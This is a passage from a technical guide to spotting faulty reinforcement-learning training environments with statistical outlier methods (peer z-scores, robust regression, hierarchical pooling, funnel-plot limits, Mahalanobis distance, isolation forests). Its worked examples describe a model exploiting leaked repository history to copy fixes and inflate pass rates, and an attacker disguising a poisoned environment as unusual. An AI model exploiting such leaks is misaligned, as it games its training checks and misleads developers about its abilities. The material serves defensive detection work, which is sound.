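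Neither remedy works if several suppliers make the same mistake. Zarov and colleagues found the full repository history, including the official fix, in both SWE-Gym and OpenSWE. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public containers for SWE-Bench-Pro can also keep later history. Two suppliers may also buy from the same subcontractor or start from the same public code. It is therefore worth recording each environment's template, base image and data source, and applying the limits to those as well as to the supplier.

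### Reference environments

When most of a family may be faulty, the developer needs some environments whose quality doesn't depend on the others. These could be a few environments per family that the developer's own staff build, check by hand and keep unchanged. The hand checks are necessary because environments built in-house can also be faulty, as some of Anthropic's were.

Reference environments don't have to be large. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, one with 50 tasks would cost $10,000 to $100,000. With eight attempts per task and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, a pass rate of 18% would have a standard error of about 4 points. The four faulty environments would be around nine standard errors above that rate, while J and K would be within one standard error of it. Detecting smaller faults, such as the 2-point effect on Qwen 3.6-flash, would require far more tasks.

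New environments should not change the reference. Park and Brociner apply this principle in health insurance. Their system learns from national Medicare data how medical procedures relate to one another, and an individual insurer's claims never alter what it has learned.

The closest peer of an environment is a repaired copy of it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* sets out such a comparison for SWE-Bench-Pro. The cleaned copy has the same working files and starting commit but none of the later history. If the model was using that history, its pass rate should fall on the cleaned copy. Otherwise, the two pass rates should differ only by chance. The tasks are the same, so there is no need to account for differences in difficulty. But this only works for faults that somebody already suspects and knows how to remove, so it is better suited to checking an environment that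 has already been flagged than to screening thousands of them.

### When to rebuild the groups

Groups based on labels or attributes need rebuilding mostly only when environments are added, removed or changed. But the attributes that matter may change as the model improves. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest that an agent with a different way of finding files might have less trouble with large repositories. A model could learn a better way to find files during training, which would make repository size less useful for choosing peers.

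Groups based on behaviour become outdated sooner. According to Phua and colleagues, Bolton and Hand used a thirteen-week window to choose peers for card accounts. A model may change a lot in that time, so a developer might rebuild these groups every few hundred steps.

Rebuilding the peer groups can hide a fault that comparison with the old groups would have revealed. Suppose the developer chooses new peers for L at step 200, after the model has found the leak. L's nearest neighbours by current pass rate are now F, C, A, B and E, and it scores −1.0 against them. From then on, L looks like an ordinary one-file environment. The developer should therefore score every environment against its old peers first and set any outliers aside for review. Those outliers should keep their old peer groups and stay out of other environments' groups until a reviewer has cleared them.

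It also helps to calculate scores with both the old and new peer groups at each changeover. If the ranking changes as much as Park and Brociner's did between quarters, comparing the two sets of scores shows whether the environments changed or only their peers did.

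## Handling differences within a task family

L scored only −0.1 at step 200 when compared with all the other bug-repair environments. The family contains two groups, one with pass rates between 57% and 68% and the other, apart from L, between 15% and 22%. The leak raised L's pass rate from the lower group's range to the edge of the upper group's, close to the family's median.

Statisticians call a family of dissimilar environments a mixture. A developer can split the family, compare its members on a measure where they are more alike, or adjust for the differences statistically. Each remedy has a drawback. Adjustment, for example, can remove the evidence of a fault along with the differences.

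### Signs of a mixture

The simplest check is to plot the pass rates and look for two peaks. Step 0 is the best time to look, because a leak cannot affect the pass rates before the model discovers it. In the example, no environment starts with a pass rate between 12% and 36%. A gap among twelve environments can be luck, so the plot is more convincing in a large family.

Another sign is a spread far larger than the sampling error. At step 200, the twelve pass rates have a standard deviation of 23 points, while each has a sampling error of about 2 points.

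The scores may also line up with an attribute. The six environments above the family's median are exactly the six one-file environments. If the number of files were unrelated to the pass rate, a split this clean in either direction would happen in about one in 462 families. The split is strong evidence of a relationship if the developer chose the attribute in advance. A developer who tried 54 unrelated attributes, the number that Al-Haque and Johnson measured, would find at least one clean split by luck about 11% of the time.

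Peer-group quality, the average squared distance that the card fraud team used, gives a similar warning. On the log odds at step 0, G's average squared distance is 1.86 from the other eleven environments and 0.03 from the other five multi-file ones. A single faulty environment would have a high average distance but barely change the averages for the others, whereas in a mixture every environment has a high average.

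### Splitting the family

The obvious remedy is to divide the family into strata (groups that share an attribute) and score each environment within its stratum. L then scores 21, as before.

Each further split leaves fewer peers in a stratum. Suppose the developer also splits the multi-file environments by programming language, and only G and I share L's language. L still scores about 18 against those two, but if environment I also leaks and has a 53% pass rate, L's score drops to 0.8. A single leak among two peers is therefore enough to defeat the method, which could tolerate two leaks among five. Smaller groups also produce more false alarms, roughly three times as many with five peers as with ten.

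Li and Wang (2026), in *FOX*, describe the same tension in software that searches data tables for unusual patterns. They group patterns that describe the same kind of quantity, because comparing scores across different kinds has no clear meaning. They also warn that subdividing further can make the system less sensitive to real deviations.

A little algebra helps to decide whether a split is worth making. If two equally large groups each have a standard deviation of $s$ and their averages differ by $d$, the merged group has a standard deviation of

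$$\sqrt{s^2 + d^2/4}$$

When $d$ equals $s$, merging increases the spread by only 12%, and the benefits of extra peers probably outweigh that. When $d$ is twice $s$, the increase is 41%. In the example, the one-file and multi-file environments are about 2.1 apart in log odds and have typical spreads of 0.1 to 0.2, so $d$ is more than ten times $s$ and they should clearly be split.

Splitting also works poorly when an attribute varies gradually. A boundary at 50 lines would group an environment whose typical solution has 51 lines with one whose typical solution has 400, and separate it from one whose typical solution has 49.

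### Comparing change instead of level

The developer can identify L as an outlier by its learning speed without splitting the environments into groups. Among all twelve environments, L's speed of 2.23 scores 8.8, or 11 if the developer leaves L out of the standard.

Subtracting the log odds at step 0 from those at step 200 removes any constant difference in difficulty. Suppose an environment's log odds are the sum of a term for how hard its tasks are and a term for how far the model has progressed. The difficulty term is the same at both steps, so it cancels. This is why the two types of repair have fairly similar learning speeds despite very different pass rates.

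Some difference clearly remains. If difficulty also affects how fast the model learns, the cancellation is incomplete, and comparing L only with multi-file environments gives a higher score of about 14, using a sampling error of 0.11 as the floor.

Learning speed still doesn't reveal a leak that is present from the start, because the subtraction cancels a constant leak just as it cancels constant difficulty.

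A starting measurement that is unusually high or low by chance can also distort the change. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from English hospitals, which the government required to cut infections with the bacterium MRSA each year by 20% of a single year's count. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 cases in one year and 23 in the next, which became its baseline. Over the following three years it had 40, 41 and 38 cases, missing its target each time. The low count was probably luck, and the later counts just returned to normal. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

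If an environment scores low at step 0 by chance, the model will likewise appear to learn it quickly. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend averaging the baseline over several periods. A model in training changes too quickly for that, but the developer can run more attempts with the saved step 0 model, preferably on more tasks.

### Regression on measured attributes

Regression keeps the whole family together and changes what the developer expects of each environment. The simplest version predicts the log odds of passing from one attribute:

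$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + e_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the pass rate of environment $i$, $x_i$ is the attribute, and $e_i$ is the residual, the part of the log odds that the attribute does not explain. The developer then computes robust z-scores from the residuals instead of the pass rates.

Suppose $x_i$ is 0 for one-file repairs and 1 for multi-file repairs. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit the line, minimises the sum of the squared residuals, so L's very large residual pulls the line towards L and raises the expected pass rate for multi-file repairs from about 18% to 23%. L also inflates the standard deviation of the residuals. Masking therefore occurs again, and L ends up 2.7 standard deviations above the line, within the usual limit of 3.

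A robust alternative is to minimise the sum of the absolute residuals. With a single yes-or-no attribute, this amounts to using the median of each group. The expected log odds are 0.55 for one-file repairs and −1.48 for multi-file repairs. L's residual is 1.72, the MAD of all twelve residuals is 0.154, and L's score is

$$\frac{0.6745 \times 1.72}{0.154} = 7.5$$

This is lower than L's score of 21 within its stratum, mainly because the spread now includes the one-file environments, which vary more. The benefit is that the estimate of the spread uses data from all twelve environments.

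Regression is more useful when the attribute is continuous. Suppose the typical solution has 12 lines in the one-file environments and 100 in the multi-file ones. A straight line through the two median pass rates, plotted against the logarithm of solution length, predicts a pass rate of 38% for a new environment with 35-line solutions. Neither stratum would be a sensible standard for that environment. The prediction assumes that pass rates fall steadily between 12 and 100 lines, and the example has no other environments in that range to test this.

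Twelve environments can support one attribute, perhaps two. Individual tasks provide far more data, and Shekhar and colleagues worked at the equivalent level with patients. They modelled each patient's total payment as

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + X_i\beta + \sum_j \alpha_j H_{j,i} + \epsilon_i$$

where $X_i$ describes the patient's medical history and location, and $H_{j,i}$ is the number of the patient's stays at hospital $j$. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the hospital's suspicion score, in dollars per stay. Estimating the hospital terms together with the patient terms matters. Without them, if dishonest hospitals attracted a certain type of patient, the model would learn that such patients are expensive and would excuse the hospitals.

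For environments, the equivalent model would predict the log odds of passing each task from the task's attributes plus one term for its environment. It can only adjust for attributes that vary among the tasks within an environment. If every task in L has the same time limit, the model can't separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of L. A second regression on the environment terms can adjust for attributes that are constant within an environment, but its sample size is again the number of environments.

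Hospitals named in the Justice Department's press releases had clearly higher coefficients than the rest, and more of them appeared at the top of a ranking by coefficient than at the top of a ranking by average payment. A large coefficient may still reflect specialised care, as it may for the Cleveland Clinic, whose coefficient was $29,844, roughly three times the average expenditure.

Park and Brociner are more sceptical of residuals. They forecast providers' billing with several models and used the forecast error as a signal, but the errors mixed innocent changes in billing with behaviour that might deserve concern. More elaborate models helped little, because the previous quarter's figure already captured most of what was predictable. Their residuals came from forecasts over time, but the same objection applies to residuals from comparisons between providers. Al-Haque and Johnson's attributes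 left about 60% of the variance in task pass rates unexplained, so an environment's residual will reflect plenty besides faults. A reviewer should see the actual pass rate, the expected one and the attributes used to predict it, as well as the residual.

### Partial pooling

When a stratum has only three or four environments, the developer has to choose between a noisy average from those few and a steadier average from a family that may not resemble them. A hierarchical model, which treats environments as members of groups and groups as members of a family, combines the two. The weight on the group's own average is

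$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}$$

where $t$ is the standard deviation between the true averages of the groups, $s$ is the standard deviation between environments within a group, and $n$ is the number of environments in the group. The family's average gets the remaining weight, $1 - w$.

Suppose a Rust repair environment has three Rust peers. Their log odds average −1.0, which corresponds to a pass rate of 27%. The average over all language groups is −1.8, or 14%. With $s = 0.3$, the results are as follows.

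| Spread between groups ($t$) | Weight on the Rust average | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 21% |

If language groups usually differ a lot, the Rust average is believable and the model hardly changes it. If they usually differ little, an average this far from the others is partly luck, so the model moves it towards the family average.

The score depends on the expected rate. If 40% of attempts in the environment being examined pass, its pass rate is 1.7 standard deviations above the rate predicted from its three peers alone, allowing for the uncertainty in their average. With pooling and $t = 0.2$, it is 2.9 standard deviations above the expected rate. Pooling can also lower a score, when the peers' pass rates are below the family's.

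A hierarchical model can also score whole groups, which helps when every member shares a fault. The Rust average is 0.8 above the family's, and the averages of healthy groups of three would vary around the family's average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2 + s^2/n}$. The Rust group is therefore 3.0 standard deviations out if $t = 0.2$, which makes it worth checking even if its members all have the same value, but only 1.0 out if $t = 0.8$.

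The amount of pooling therefore depends on $t$, which is hard to estimate from a few groups. Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, recommend allowing for this uncertainty when there are few units, either by adjusting the estimates or by using a fully Bayesian model. A family with two strata, such as the bug repairs, gives only one difference for estimating $t$. Pooling would be pointless for the bug repairs anyway, because their two averages are so far apart that each would get a weight above 0.99.

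The formula for $w$ is also used in health care to measure how reliably a score can distinguish one provider from another. John Adams's 2009 tutorial for RAND, *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*, describes reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. Adams stresses that reliability also depends on the population, and can fall as providers improve and become more alike. The same may happen with environments late in training, when the model passes nearly everything and few real differences in pass rate remain.

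He et al. report earlier suggestions that a quality measure should have a reliability of at least 0.7. Applied to pooling as a rough rule, this would mean relying on a group's own average once its weight reaches 0.7, which takes six environments when $s = 0.3$ and $t = 0.2$.

### Wider limits for ordinary variation

Even in a good stratum, healthy environments differ by more than sampling error. At step 200, the pass rates of the six one-file environments have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with a sampling error of 2.3 points. Health-care statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion, and have had to deal with it because hospitals are never fully comparable either.

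They often display the problem in a funnel plot, which shows each hospital's rate against its size. The limits narrow as size increases, because large hospitals have less sampling error. Limits that allow only for sampling error can flag a large share of the hospitals. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a worked example for statistical software, uses data on the lengths of patients' stays. Of its 54 points, 25 fell outside the limits before an adjustment for overdispersion and 9 after it.

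Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe two adjustments. Let $z_i$ be the distance of unit $i$ from the average, divided by its sampling error $s_i$. The multiplicative adjustment estimates a single factor from all $I$ units and divides every score by its square root:

$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i z_i^2, \qquad z_i^{\text{adj}} = \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\hat\phi}}$$

The additive adjustment instead assumes that the true rates of healthy units vary around the average $m$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$:

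$$z_i^{\text{adj}} = \frac{y_i - m}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + \tau^2}}$$

If the sampling errors are about equal, $\tau^2$ is roughly the observed variance minus the sampling variance. For the one-file environments, this gives $\tau = 3.8$ points.

The adjustments differ most for environments with large probe sets. Suppose one environment has a sampling error of 2 points and another has 0.5. With $\hat\phi = 4$, the multiplicative method doubles these to 4 points and 1 point. With $\tau = 3.5$ points, the additive method gives 4.0 and 3.5. The second environment's error stays large under the additive method because measuring an environment more precisely does not make its tasks any more like those of its peers.

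Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive method because real funnels often stop narrowing among the largest hospitals. They compared the methods on emergency deaths at 168 hospital trusts. Of the two adjusted plots, only the additive one left Mid Staffordshire, the outlying trust they highlight, above the upper limit.

The one-file environments show why some adjustment is necessary. Limits set three sampling errors either side of their average run from 56% to 70% and contain all six environments. With ten times as many tasks, the limits would narrow to 60%–65% and exclude five of the six, although nothing is wrong with any of them. With that many tasks, the additive limits would run from 51% to 74%.

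Jones and Spiegelhalter identify a related mistake, which is to look for outliers by testing whether a unit differs from the average. Suppose the average pass rate is 18% and an environment has 21%, which is 0.2 higher in log odds. Its sampling error is 0.05, and healthy environments vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The environment is four sampling errors above the average, so a hierarchical model would put the probability that its true rate is above average close to 1. But about half of all healthy environments are above average. When the spread of healthy environments is combined with the sampling error, this environment is only 0.97 standard deviations above the average. Jones and Spiegelhalter found this mistake in several published studies, and they warn that statistical software may report the wrong standard error for finding outliers.

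Even with the right standard error, the threshold for flagging an environment should depend on the number of comparisons. Ohlssen, Sharples and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *A hierarchical modelling framework for identifying unusual performance in health care providers*, ask whether a provider is worse than the worst one expected in a healthy population. Among 1,000 healthy environments with normally distributed scores, the highest score would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so a score 3 standard deviations above is unremarkable in a collection that large.

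The robust z-score from earlier already accounts for overdispersion because its spread comes from the peers, not from sampling theory. The score is adequate when all the probe sets are about the same size. When sizes vary, the developer can estimate $\tau$ for the stratum and add each environment's sampling variance, as in the additive formula.

Splitting a mixed family is better than widening its limits. Across the whole bug-repair family, $\hat\phi$ is about 86, and limits of three adjusted standard errors run from below 0% to above 100%, so no environment could be flagged. Jones and Spiegelhalter measure the share of total variation that sampling error does not explain. This share was 17% for deaths after heart surgery in New York, where the state had adjusted carefully for patients' risks, and 87% for a hospital infection in England, where there was very little adjustment. In the bug-repair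 example, the share is 99% for the whole family, about 74% for the one-file environments and about 50% for the multi-file ones without L. A share near 100% is a reason to look for a missing attribute before widening the limits.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues list several causes of overdispersion: samples so large that trivial differences become significant, policy choices by the hospitals, poor adjustment for patients' risks, and real differences in the quality of care. The last cause is a problem for environments because, if faults are common, they contribute to the extra variation, and limits wide enough to cover it will not flag them.

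To limit this effect, the same paper Winsorizes the scores before estimating the spread. It sets the highest 10% of scores to the 90th percentile and the lowest 10% to the 10th percentile. This protects the estimate against a few extreme units at each end. Anthropic flagged over 10% of its environments, so if most of the faults in a family push pass rates upwards, Winsorizing 10% at the top may not be enough. The median and MAD tolerate a larger share of outliers.

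### Controlling for too much

The earlier rule against choosing peers by any quantity that the fault can change also applies to regression. Adjusting for such a quantity can erase the signal, a mistake statisticians call over-adjustment.

Suppose the model makes about 12 tool calls in a one-file repair and 40 in a healthy multi-file repair. In L, it copies the leaked fix and needs only 12. If the developer replaces the number of files with the number of tool calls in the regression, L's expected pass rate becomes 62% and its score falls from 7.5 to −1.0, even though tool calls separate the easy environments from the hard ones almost perfectly.

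Including both attributes is no better. L would be the only multi-file environment with short rollouts, so the regression could fit it exactly and leave a residual of zero. The same happens with any attribute that only the faulty environment has.

A useful test is whether the attribute would stay the same if the fault were repaired. Closing L's leak would make its rollouts longer but would not change the length of the reference solution. Difficulty passes if people rated it from the instructions, but fails if it was measured by a model's success rate in the same environment. This problem complicated Rajan's matching of SWE-bench tasks.

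Adjusting for the supplier causes a less obvious problem. If the regression has a term for each supplier, that term will absorb any fault that all of the supplier's environments share, and the residuals will show only differences among them. The developer can still estimate the supplier terms but should treat a large one as a finding about the supplier rather than subtract it.

Adjusting too little is also a problem, because hard environments will look broken and easy ones will look leaky. If an attribute might depend on the fault, it is safest to compute the scores with and without adjusting for it. If an environment is unusual only before the adjustment, the reviewer should find out why the attribute has that value. For L, the reviewer would ask how the model repairs several files in 12 tool calls.

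### Environments without peers

Some environments resemble nothing else in the collection. The fictional pillow manufacturer mentioned earlier could easily be the only environment of its kind that a developer owns.

Regression will produce an expected pass rate even for an environment whose attributes lie outside the range of the others. Suppose a new environment asks for rewrites of about 5,000 lines. Extrapolating from a regression fitted to repairs of 12 to 100 lines gives an expected pass rate of 0.5%. If the model passes 5% of its attempts, the environment scores 10, which looks as alarming as a serious leak. That score results from the extrapolation and is not evidence of a fault. A developer should check that an environment's attributes lie within the range of the others before using the prediction.

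When an environment has no suitable peers, its score should stay blank, because a zero would place it among the most ordinary environments. It then goes on a list for direct inspection, separate from the list of environments with high scores.

Reviewers need to set aside time for this list. If they only get to the environments with high scores, the unusual ones will enter training unchecked, and an attacker could avoid peer comparison by making a poisoned environment unusual.

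### Choosing a remedy

The table below is for pass rates. Learning speed is also worth comparing in every row with a score, because it needs less adjustment for difficulty. The boundaries are judgments based on the calculations above and the earlier minimum of five peers, and nobody has tested them on training environments.

| Close peers | Spread among them | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more | Near the sampling error | Score within the group, with the sampling error as a floor. |
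| Ten or more | Well above the sampling error, with one peak | Score within the group, using additive limits if probe sets differ in size. |
| Ten or more | Two peaks, or scores that follow an attribute | Split the group if each part keeps at least five peers. Otherwise, use regression. |
| Five to nine | Near the sampling error | Score within the group, and borrow a spread estimate from similar groups. |
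| Five to nine | Well above the sampling error | Use robust regression across the family on one or two attributes that the fault cannot change. |
| Two to four | Small enough for a pooling weight of 0.7 or more | Use the group's own average for a provisional score, and inspect the environment directly. |
| Two to four | Too large for a pooling weight of 0.7 | Pool with the family for a provisional score, and inspect the environment directly. |
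| None or one | Cannot be judged | Report that no comparison is possible, and inspect the environment directly. |

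## Scoring several measures together

Each score so far uses only one measure. A faulty environment can look normal on every measure and still have a combination of values that no healthy environment has.

### A fault that no single score reveals

Suppose the developer buys more multi-file repair environments, and one of them, M, has 30 peers.

| Measure | Median of peers | Spread of peers | M | M's z-score |
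|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds of passing at step 0 | −2.20 (10%) | 0.40 | −2.80 (6%) | −1.5 |
| Learning speed | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| Tool calls per rollout | 40 | 8 | 28 | −1.5 |

None of these scores is near the limit of 3.5. But suppose that in peer environments with a low starting pass rate, the model usually learns slowly and needs long rollouts. M also has a low starting pass rate, yet the model learns fast there and its rollouts are short. This unusual combination suggests that the model may have found a shortcut in some of M's tasks. A reviewer looking for high pass rates would not open M, because its pass rate rises only from 6% to 13%, while a typical peer reaches 18%.

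### Which measures to include

The table below lists five candidate measures and the faults that could cause an extreme value in each. Each extreme value can also have innocent causes, such as easy tasks.

| Measure | If unusually high | If unusually low |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pass rate | Answers leaked from the start | Broken setup |
| Learning speed | A trick the model has just found | Random verifier errors or impossible tasks |
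| Spread between tasks | A leak in some of the tasks | A verifier that hardly responds to the answer |
| Rollout length | Failing tools | Copied answers |
| Training pass rate minus held-out pass rate | False accepts | False rejects |

A convenient measure of the spread between tasks is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_t)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $p_t$ is the true pass rate of task $t$ and $\bar{p}$ is their average. This is the correlation between attempts at the same task, which the developer already needs for the standard error. In an environment with a 30% pass rate, $\rho$ is 1 if the model always passes 30% of the tasks and never passes the others. It is 0 if every task has a 30% pass rate, as it would with a verifier that accepts 30% of answers at random.

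The held-out pass rate comes from a second check that never gives reward in training, such as extra hidden tests or a person's grading. If the training verifier accepts 56% of L's attempts and the extra tests accept 20%, the gap is 36 points. Of all the measures, this gap depends least on the choice of peers, because two accurate checks should agree however hard the tasks are. It is also the most expensive to measure, and errors in the second check will produce some gap even in healthy environments.

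Although rollout length was a bad measure to adjust for, it is a good one to score here, because short rollouts are themselves evidence.

Adding measures can hide a faulty environment. An environment three standard deviations out on one measure has a squared distance of 9, well above the 97.5% limit of 5.0 for a single measure. If the developer adds nine measures unrelated to the fault, the squared distance rises to about 18 on average, but the limit rises to 20.5. The calculation in the next part also fails if the measures include the log odds at step 0, the log odds at step 200 and the learning speed, because the learning speed is exactly the difference between the other two.

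An unluckily low result at step 0 can also produce the same pattern as M. To prevent this, the developer can run eight more attempts at each task with the saved model, then use one set of attempts to measure the starting pass rate and the other to measure the learning speed.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which the card fraud team used on three measures of spending, takes correlations into account:

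$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ contains the environment's measures, $\mu$ contains the peers' averages, and $\Sigma$ is the peers' covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each measure and the covariance of each pair.

Suppose that among M's peers, starting pass rate and learning speed have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with rollout length. M's distance is then 3.9. An environment with equally large deviations in the usual pattern (a high start, fast learning and short rollouts) has a distance of 1.8. If the measures were uncorrelated, both distances would be 2.6.

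If the three measures are normally distributed with a known covariance, 97.5% of healthy environments have a distance below 3.06. M is above that limit. This limit would also flag 25 of every 1,000 healthy environments, so a large collection needs a stricter one.

M's distance of 3.9 has no sign and doesn't show which measure is odd. The developer can give a reviewer much more useful information by predicting each measure from the other two. Based on how fast the model learns M and how short its rollouts are, M's starting pass rate should have been about 15%, but it was 6%, which is 3.5 standard deviations lower than predicted. The other two measures are each only about 2 standard deviations from their predictions.

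The method works best when the relationships between measures are roughly linear. The relationship between learning speed and pass rate may not be, since the bound that Bae and colleagues derived peaks at a pass rate of 50%. The peers should therefore start from similar pass rates.

### A covariance that faulty peers cannot distort

Faulty peers can inflate the covariance just as they inflated the standard deviation. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows this with two chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary distance shows only three mild outliers, while a robust version clearly shows eight.

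The robust version uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s. The analyst chooses a number $h$, at least half the number of observations, and looks for the $h$ observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. For two measures with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $r$, the determinant is $s_1^2 s_2^2(1-r^2)$, which is small when the points form a tight or narrow cloud. The MCD therefore takes the average and covariance from the most compact group of $h$ observations.

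Checking every possible subset would take far too long. The usual algorithm, FastMCD, works as follows:

1. Draw a few observations at random, one more than the number of measures, and compute their average and covariance.
2. Compute the distance of every observation from that average, and keep the $h$ closest.
3. Recompute the average and covariance from those $h$ observations, and find the $h$ closest again. The determinant can never rise in this step.
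4. Do this from many random starts, keep the ten best results after two rounds, and continue those until they stop changing.

A final step recovers some of the discarded information by recomputing the average and covariance from all observations within the 97.5% limit, including those outside the chosen subset.

A smaller $h$ lets the estimate withstand more faulty peers but makes it less precise. With 26 peers and five measures, the smallest sensible $h$ is 16, which withstands ten faulty peers. Setting $h$ to 75% of the peers reduces that to seven. For two measures, Hubert and colleagues give the efficiency of the estimated variances as 6% when $h$ is half the data and 26% when it is 75%. The final step raises the 6% to about 45%.

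A developer rarely knows how many peers are faulty. *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) proposes choosing the subset size $h$ from the data. The method increases $h$ one observation at a time and records the distance of the nearest observation still outside the subset. This distance tends to rise while a separate group of outliers remains outside, and to fall once members of that group enter and distort the covariance. The method stops at the first clear peak. It chose 85 of 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes and 99 of 100 genuine ones, where fixed rules would have used 53 or 75 for both. Most peer groups of environments will be smaller than these samples, and a peak among 20 environments could easily be noise.

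### How many peers the distance needs

The MCD needs more than twice as many observations as measures, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five times as many. That means at least 16 peers for three measures and 26 for five. (Their own example with all 13 wine measurements has 59 wines and falls slightly short.)

Even these numbers leave the distance imprecise. The limit of 3.06 assumes that the developer knows the true covariance. If the developer estimates it from 30 healthy peers in the ordinary way, the limit for the same false-alarm rate is 3.5. With 16 peers it is 4.0, which is too high to flag M, at 3.9. The MCD is noisier than the ordinary estimate, so its limits should be somewhat higher. Hubert and colleagues also warn that the standard limit often flags too many observations.

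For small groups, they describe a regularised version that minimises the determinant of

$$wT + (1-w)\,\text{Cov}(X_H)$$

where $\text{Cov}(X_H)$ is the covariance of the subset, $T$ is a target matrix chosen in advance, and $w$ is the weight on the target. This works even with fewer observations than measures. But if the target treats the measures as uncorrelated, the method gradually discards the information that made M unusual. With $w = 0.5$, M's correlations of 0.6 become 0.3 and its distance falls to 3.0.

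A better target is a single correlation matrix estimated from the z-scores of all the environments together. The developer can pool them because each environment's z-scores are already relative to its own peers. By the five-to-one rule, the 147 environments that Zarov and colleagues trained on would be enough for 29 measures. This assumes that the measures are related in the same way in every task family, which is worth checking in the largest families.

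### Isolation forests

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed the isolation forest in *Isolation Forest* (2008). It involves no covariance and no distances. To build one tree, the algorithm picks a measure at random and splits the environments at a random value between the lowest and highest. It then splits each part in the same way until every environment is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. An environment far from the others tends to be alone after only a few splits. The forest averages the number of splits over many trees and converts the average, $E[h]$, to a score:

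$$s = 2^{-E[h]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of environments in each tree, $H(n-1)$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}$, and $c(n)$ is roughly the average path length in a random tree of that size. An environment whose average path length equals $c(n)$ scores 0.5, and shorter paths give scores closer to 1. The score depends heavily on sample size. An average path length of 4 gives a score of 0.76 in samples of 256, where $c(256)$ is about 10.2, but only 0.52 in a group of 12, where $c(12)$ is about 4.2.

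A forest that mixes task types can give a healthy environment the highest score, as it does with the original twelve repair environments. When the forest uses only the pass rates at step 200, and its trees grow until every environment is alone, L scores 0.52. The highest score, 0.61, goes to H, a healthy environment at the edge of the gap between the two types. If the developer instead uses the regression residuals from the previous section, L scores 0.81 and no other environment scores above about 0.52.

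An isolation forest fitted to all environments also gives high anomaly scores to rare kinds of work, even when nothing is wrong with the environments. Suppose three of 256 environments involve designing slide decks, and their rollouts and pass rates are unlike those of the others. If it takes an average of three splits to separate these three from the rest, and about 1.7 more to isolate one of them, each has an average path length of 4.7 and a score of 0.73. Pelletier (2024) proves in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that the method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points, such as these three. The input should therefore be z-scores or residuals relative to peers, and environments without peers should stay out of the forest.

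Small collections may need a smaller sample size than the default. Liu, Ting and Zhou's *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* explains that building each tree from a small sample reduces masking and swamping, presumably because many trees then contain few of the faulty environments. MathWorks software uses 256 observations per tree by default, or all of them if there are fewer, so a developer with 147 environments would have to choose a smaller number to get any subsampling.

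Each split in an isolation forest uses only one measure, so the method is less suitable for a case like M, where the evidence is the correlation between measures. Wikipedia's *Isolation forest* mentions SCiForest, a 2010 extension that the same researchers designed partly to address this weakness.

### The local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded an environment's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

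$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in N_k(x)} \frac{\text{density}(y)}{\text{density}(x)}$$

The sum runs over the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$. An environment's density is the inverse of its average distance to its own neighbours, with an adjustment that evens out very short distances. If an environment is on average 0.5 from its neighbours and they are 0.1 from theirs, its factor is about 5. If its neighbours are also 0.5 from theirs, its factor is about 1, so the method allows for some families being more varied than others.

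LOF on raw pass rates has the same weakness as choosing peers by behaviour, so L looks ordinary among the one-file environments. Peer-adjusted inputs solve that problem, but LOF can still fail when a group of environments has similar faults. In the earlier example, G, H, I and L shared a faulty template that J and K did not. With $k = 3$, the four faulty environments are one another's neighbours and have factors near 1, while J and K have factors of about 10. A $k$ larger than any likely group of related faults helps, provided the collection also has enough healthy environments.

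### PRIDIT and warning signs without labels

Some evidence about an environment is categorical, such as a reviewer's record of whether rollouts have network access or whether the repository still contains its later history. Car insurers likewise have lists of warning signs about the accident, the claimant and the injury. PRIDIT, which Brockett and colleagues applied to insurance claims in 2002, turns such lists into a score without needing any examples of proven fraud.

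The method first gives each answer a number. If the answers to a question run from least to most suspicious, an answer's number is the share of cases with less suspicious answers minus the share with more suspicious ones. Suppose 70% of environments have no network access, 20% have limited access and 10% have full access. No access then gets −0.3, limited access 0.6 and full access 0.9. A rare warning sign counts for more than a common one, and the average across all cases is always zero.

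The second step uses principal component analysis to choose the weights. This method finds the weighted sum that captures the most shared variation, so warning signs that tend to occur together get large weights. For example, suppose signs A, B and C vary equally. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and C has a correlation of 0.1 with each of them, C gets about a third of the weight of A or B.

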